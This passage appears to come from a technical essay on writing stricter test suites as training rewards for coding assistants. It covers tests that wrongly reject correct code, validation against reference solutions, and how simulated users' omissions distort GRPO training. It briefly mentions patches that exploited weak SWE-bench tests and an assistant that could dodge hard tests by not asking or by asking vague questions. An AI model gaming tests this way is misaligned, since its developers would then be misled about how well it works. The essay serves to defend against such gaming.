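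The checks add little computing time, since each one needs only a few runs of a short function. Most of the work goes into writing the list and deciding what belongs on it. In larger programs, it can also be hard to break one requirement without breaking others.

It is unclear whether anyone has used this method in training. SWE-Clar groups its tests by requirement, but it evaluates finished models and checks only one deliberate violation per task. TestJack's full audit, also used for evaluation, lists the requirements and records which ones the official tests cover. Liu and colleagues did something similar in training when they strengthened loose test suites, succeeding on 4,909 of 5,351. But the wrong patches they used can only reveal gaps in a suite, not confirm that it covers every requirement.

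### When stricter tests reject correct code

The main objection to all of these new tests is that they may reject correct code. Rajan had a language model write tests to block patches that had exploited weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. In one run, 105 of the new tests gave a clear result on the reference patch, and 65 of them (61.9%) rejected it. Rajan found faults including a wrong import path and a check for the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

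A test that fails on the reference solution will usually fail on any other correct solution too. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one such test can give every rollout a zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

The standard way to deal with faulty tests is to count a test only if the reference solution passes it. This check takes little compute and catches all 65 of Rajan's faulty tests. RobustTests, TestJack and the work by Liu and colleagues all use the reference in a similar way. But the check can't show that a test catches incorrect code. When a model judged whether the new tests blocked the wrong patches, it reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

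In Rajan's later work, each test had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch when run. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. Deliberately breaking a requirement in the ratings function makes the same check possible before any assistant has written code.

Both checks can still let through a test that enforces an incidental detail. Suppose the test for [4, 4, 0, 5] expects 4.33 because the reference rounds to two decimal places. The reference passes, and the version that counts zeros fails with 3.25. But a correct function that skips the zeros and returns 4.3333 also fails. A second correct solution that makes different incidental choices would expose such a test, and accepting small numerical differences would fix it.

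The reference can also be wrong or incomplete. If it doesn't implement something the user asked for, the check discards valid tests of that requirement because the reference fails them. If it gives an answer for an input that breaks the task's rules, the check accepts a test that correct code may fail. Zhang and colleagues inspected tests that had passed their filters and found about 10% invalid.

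Such errors affect training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the validator, the LiveCodeBench score under the all-or-nothing reward fell from 67.8 to 66.0, which erased about three quarters of the gain from better tests. The compromise reward brought the score back to 67.2.

### Details the conversation never revealed

The danger is greater in conversation because the assistant's information differs between rollouts, so the same test can be fair in one and unfair in another. A reviewer can't decide whether a test is fair by reading the instructions once, as they could with a fixed prompt.

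If the assistant never asks about missing ratings and the user would have explained them, it should lose the reward for failing a test that includes a zero. That loss makes asking worthwhile. But the simulated user may not disclose the requirement when asked, as happened with the ancestry ratio in ColBench. Suppose eight rollouts all ask about missing ratings, but the user explains the zeros in only four. If those four pass and the others fail, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. Training then discourages the question in half of the rollouts because of the user's mistake. With weaker tests, all eight might have passed, so a stricter suite makes the simulated user's errors more harmful to training.

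Checking the tests against the reference doesn't catch this problem, because the reference contains the requirement whether or not the user mentions it, so developers also have to check the conversation. SWE-Clar's review of the simulated user's replies would prevent some of these errors. Developers could also leave out a group of tests when the assistant asked a specific question and the user failed to answer it.

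That exception has to be narrow. If a group of tests counted only after the user had disclosed the requirement, the assistant could avoid the hardest tests by never asking. If any unanswered question were enough to exempt a group, the assistant could ask vague questions that were likely to get vague replies.

The simulated user could explain the rounding if asked, but the shop doesn't need it, and few programmers would think to ask. A test that enforces it would reward the assistant for asking about every small detail, which would annoy users and might not improve the code. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared sets of questions from GPT-5 and a smaller model, success leveled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that the user could answer fell.

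Liu and colleagues added such details to the instructions of 1,233 single-turn tasks. For a collaborative task, developers would instead have to decide whether the user cares about the detail. If so, they should include it in the information that the simulated user draws on, so that the assistant can ask about it. If not, the test should accept any reasonable choice.
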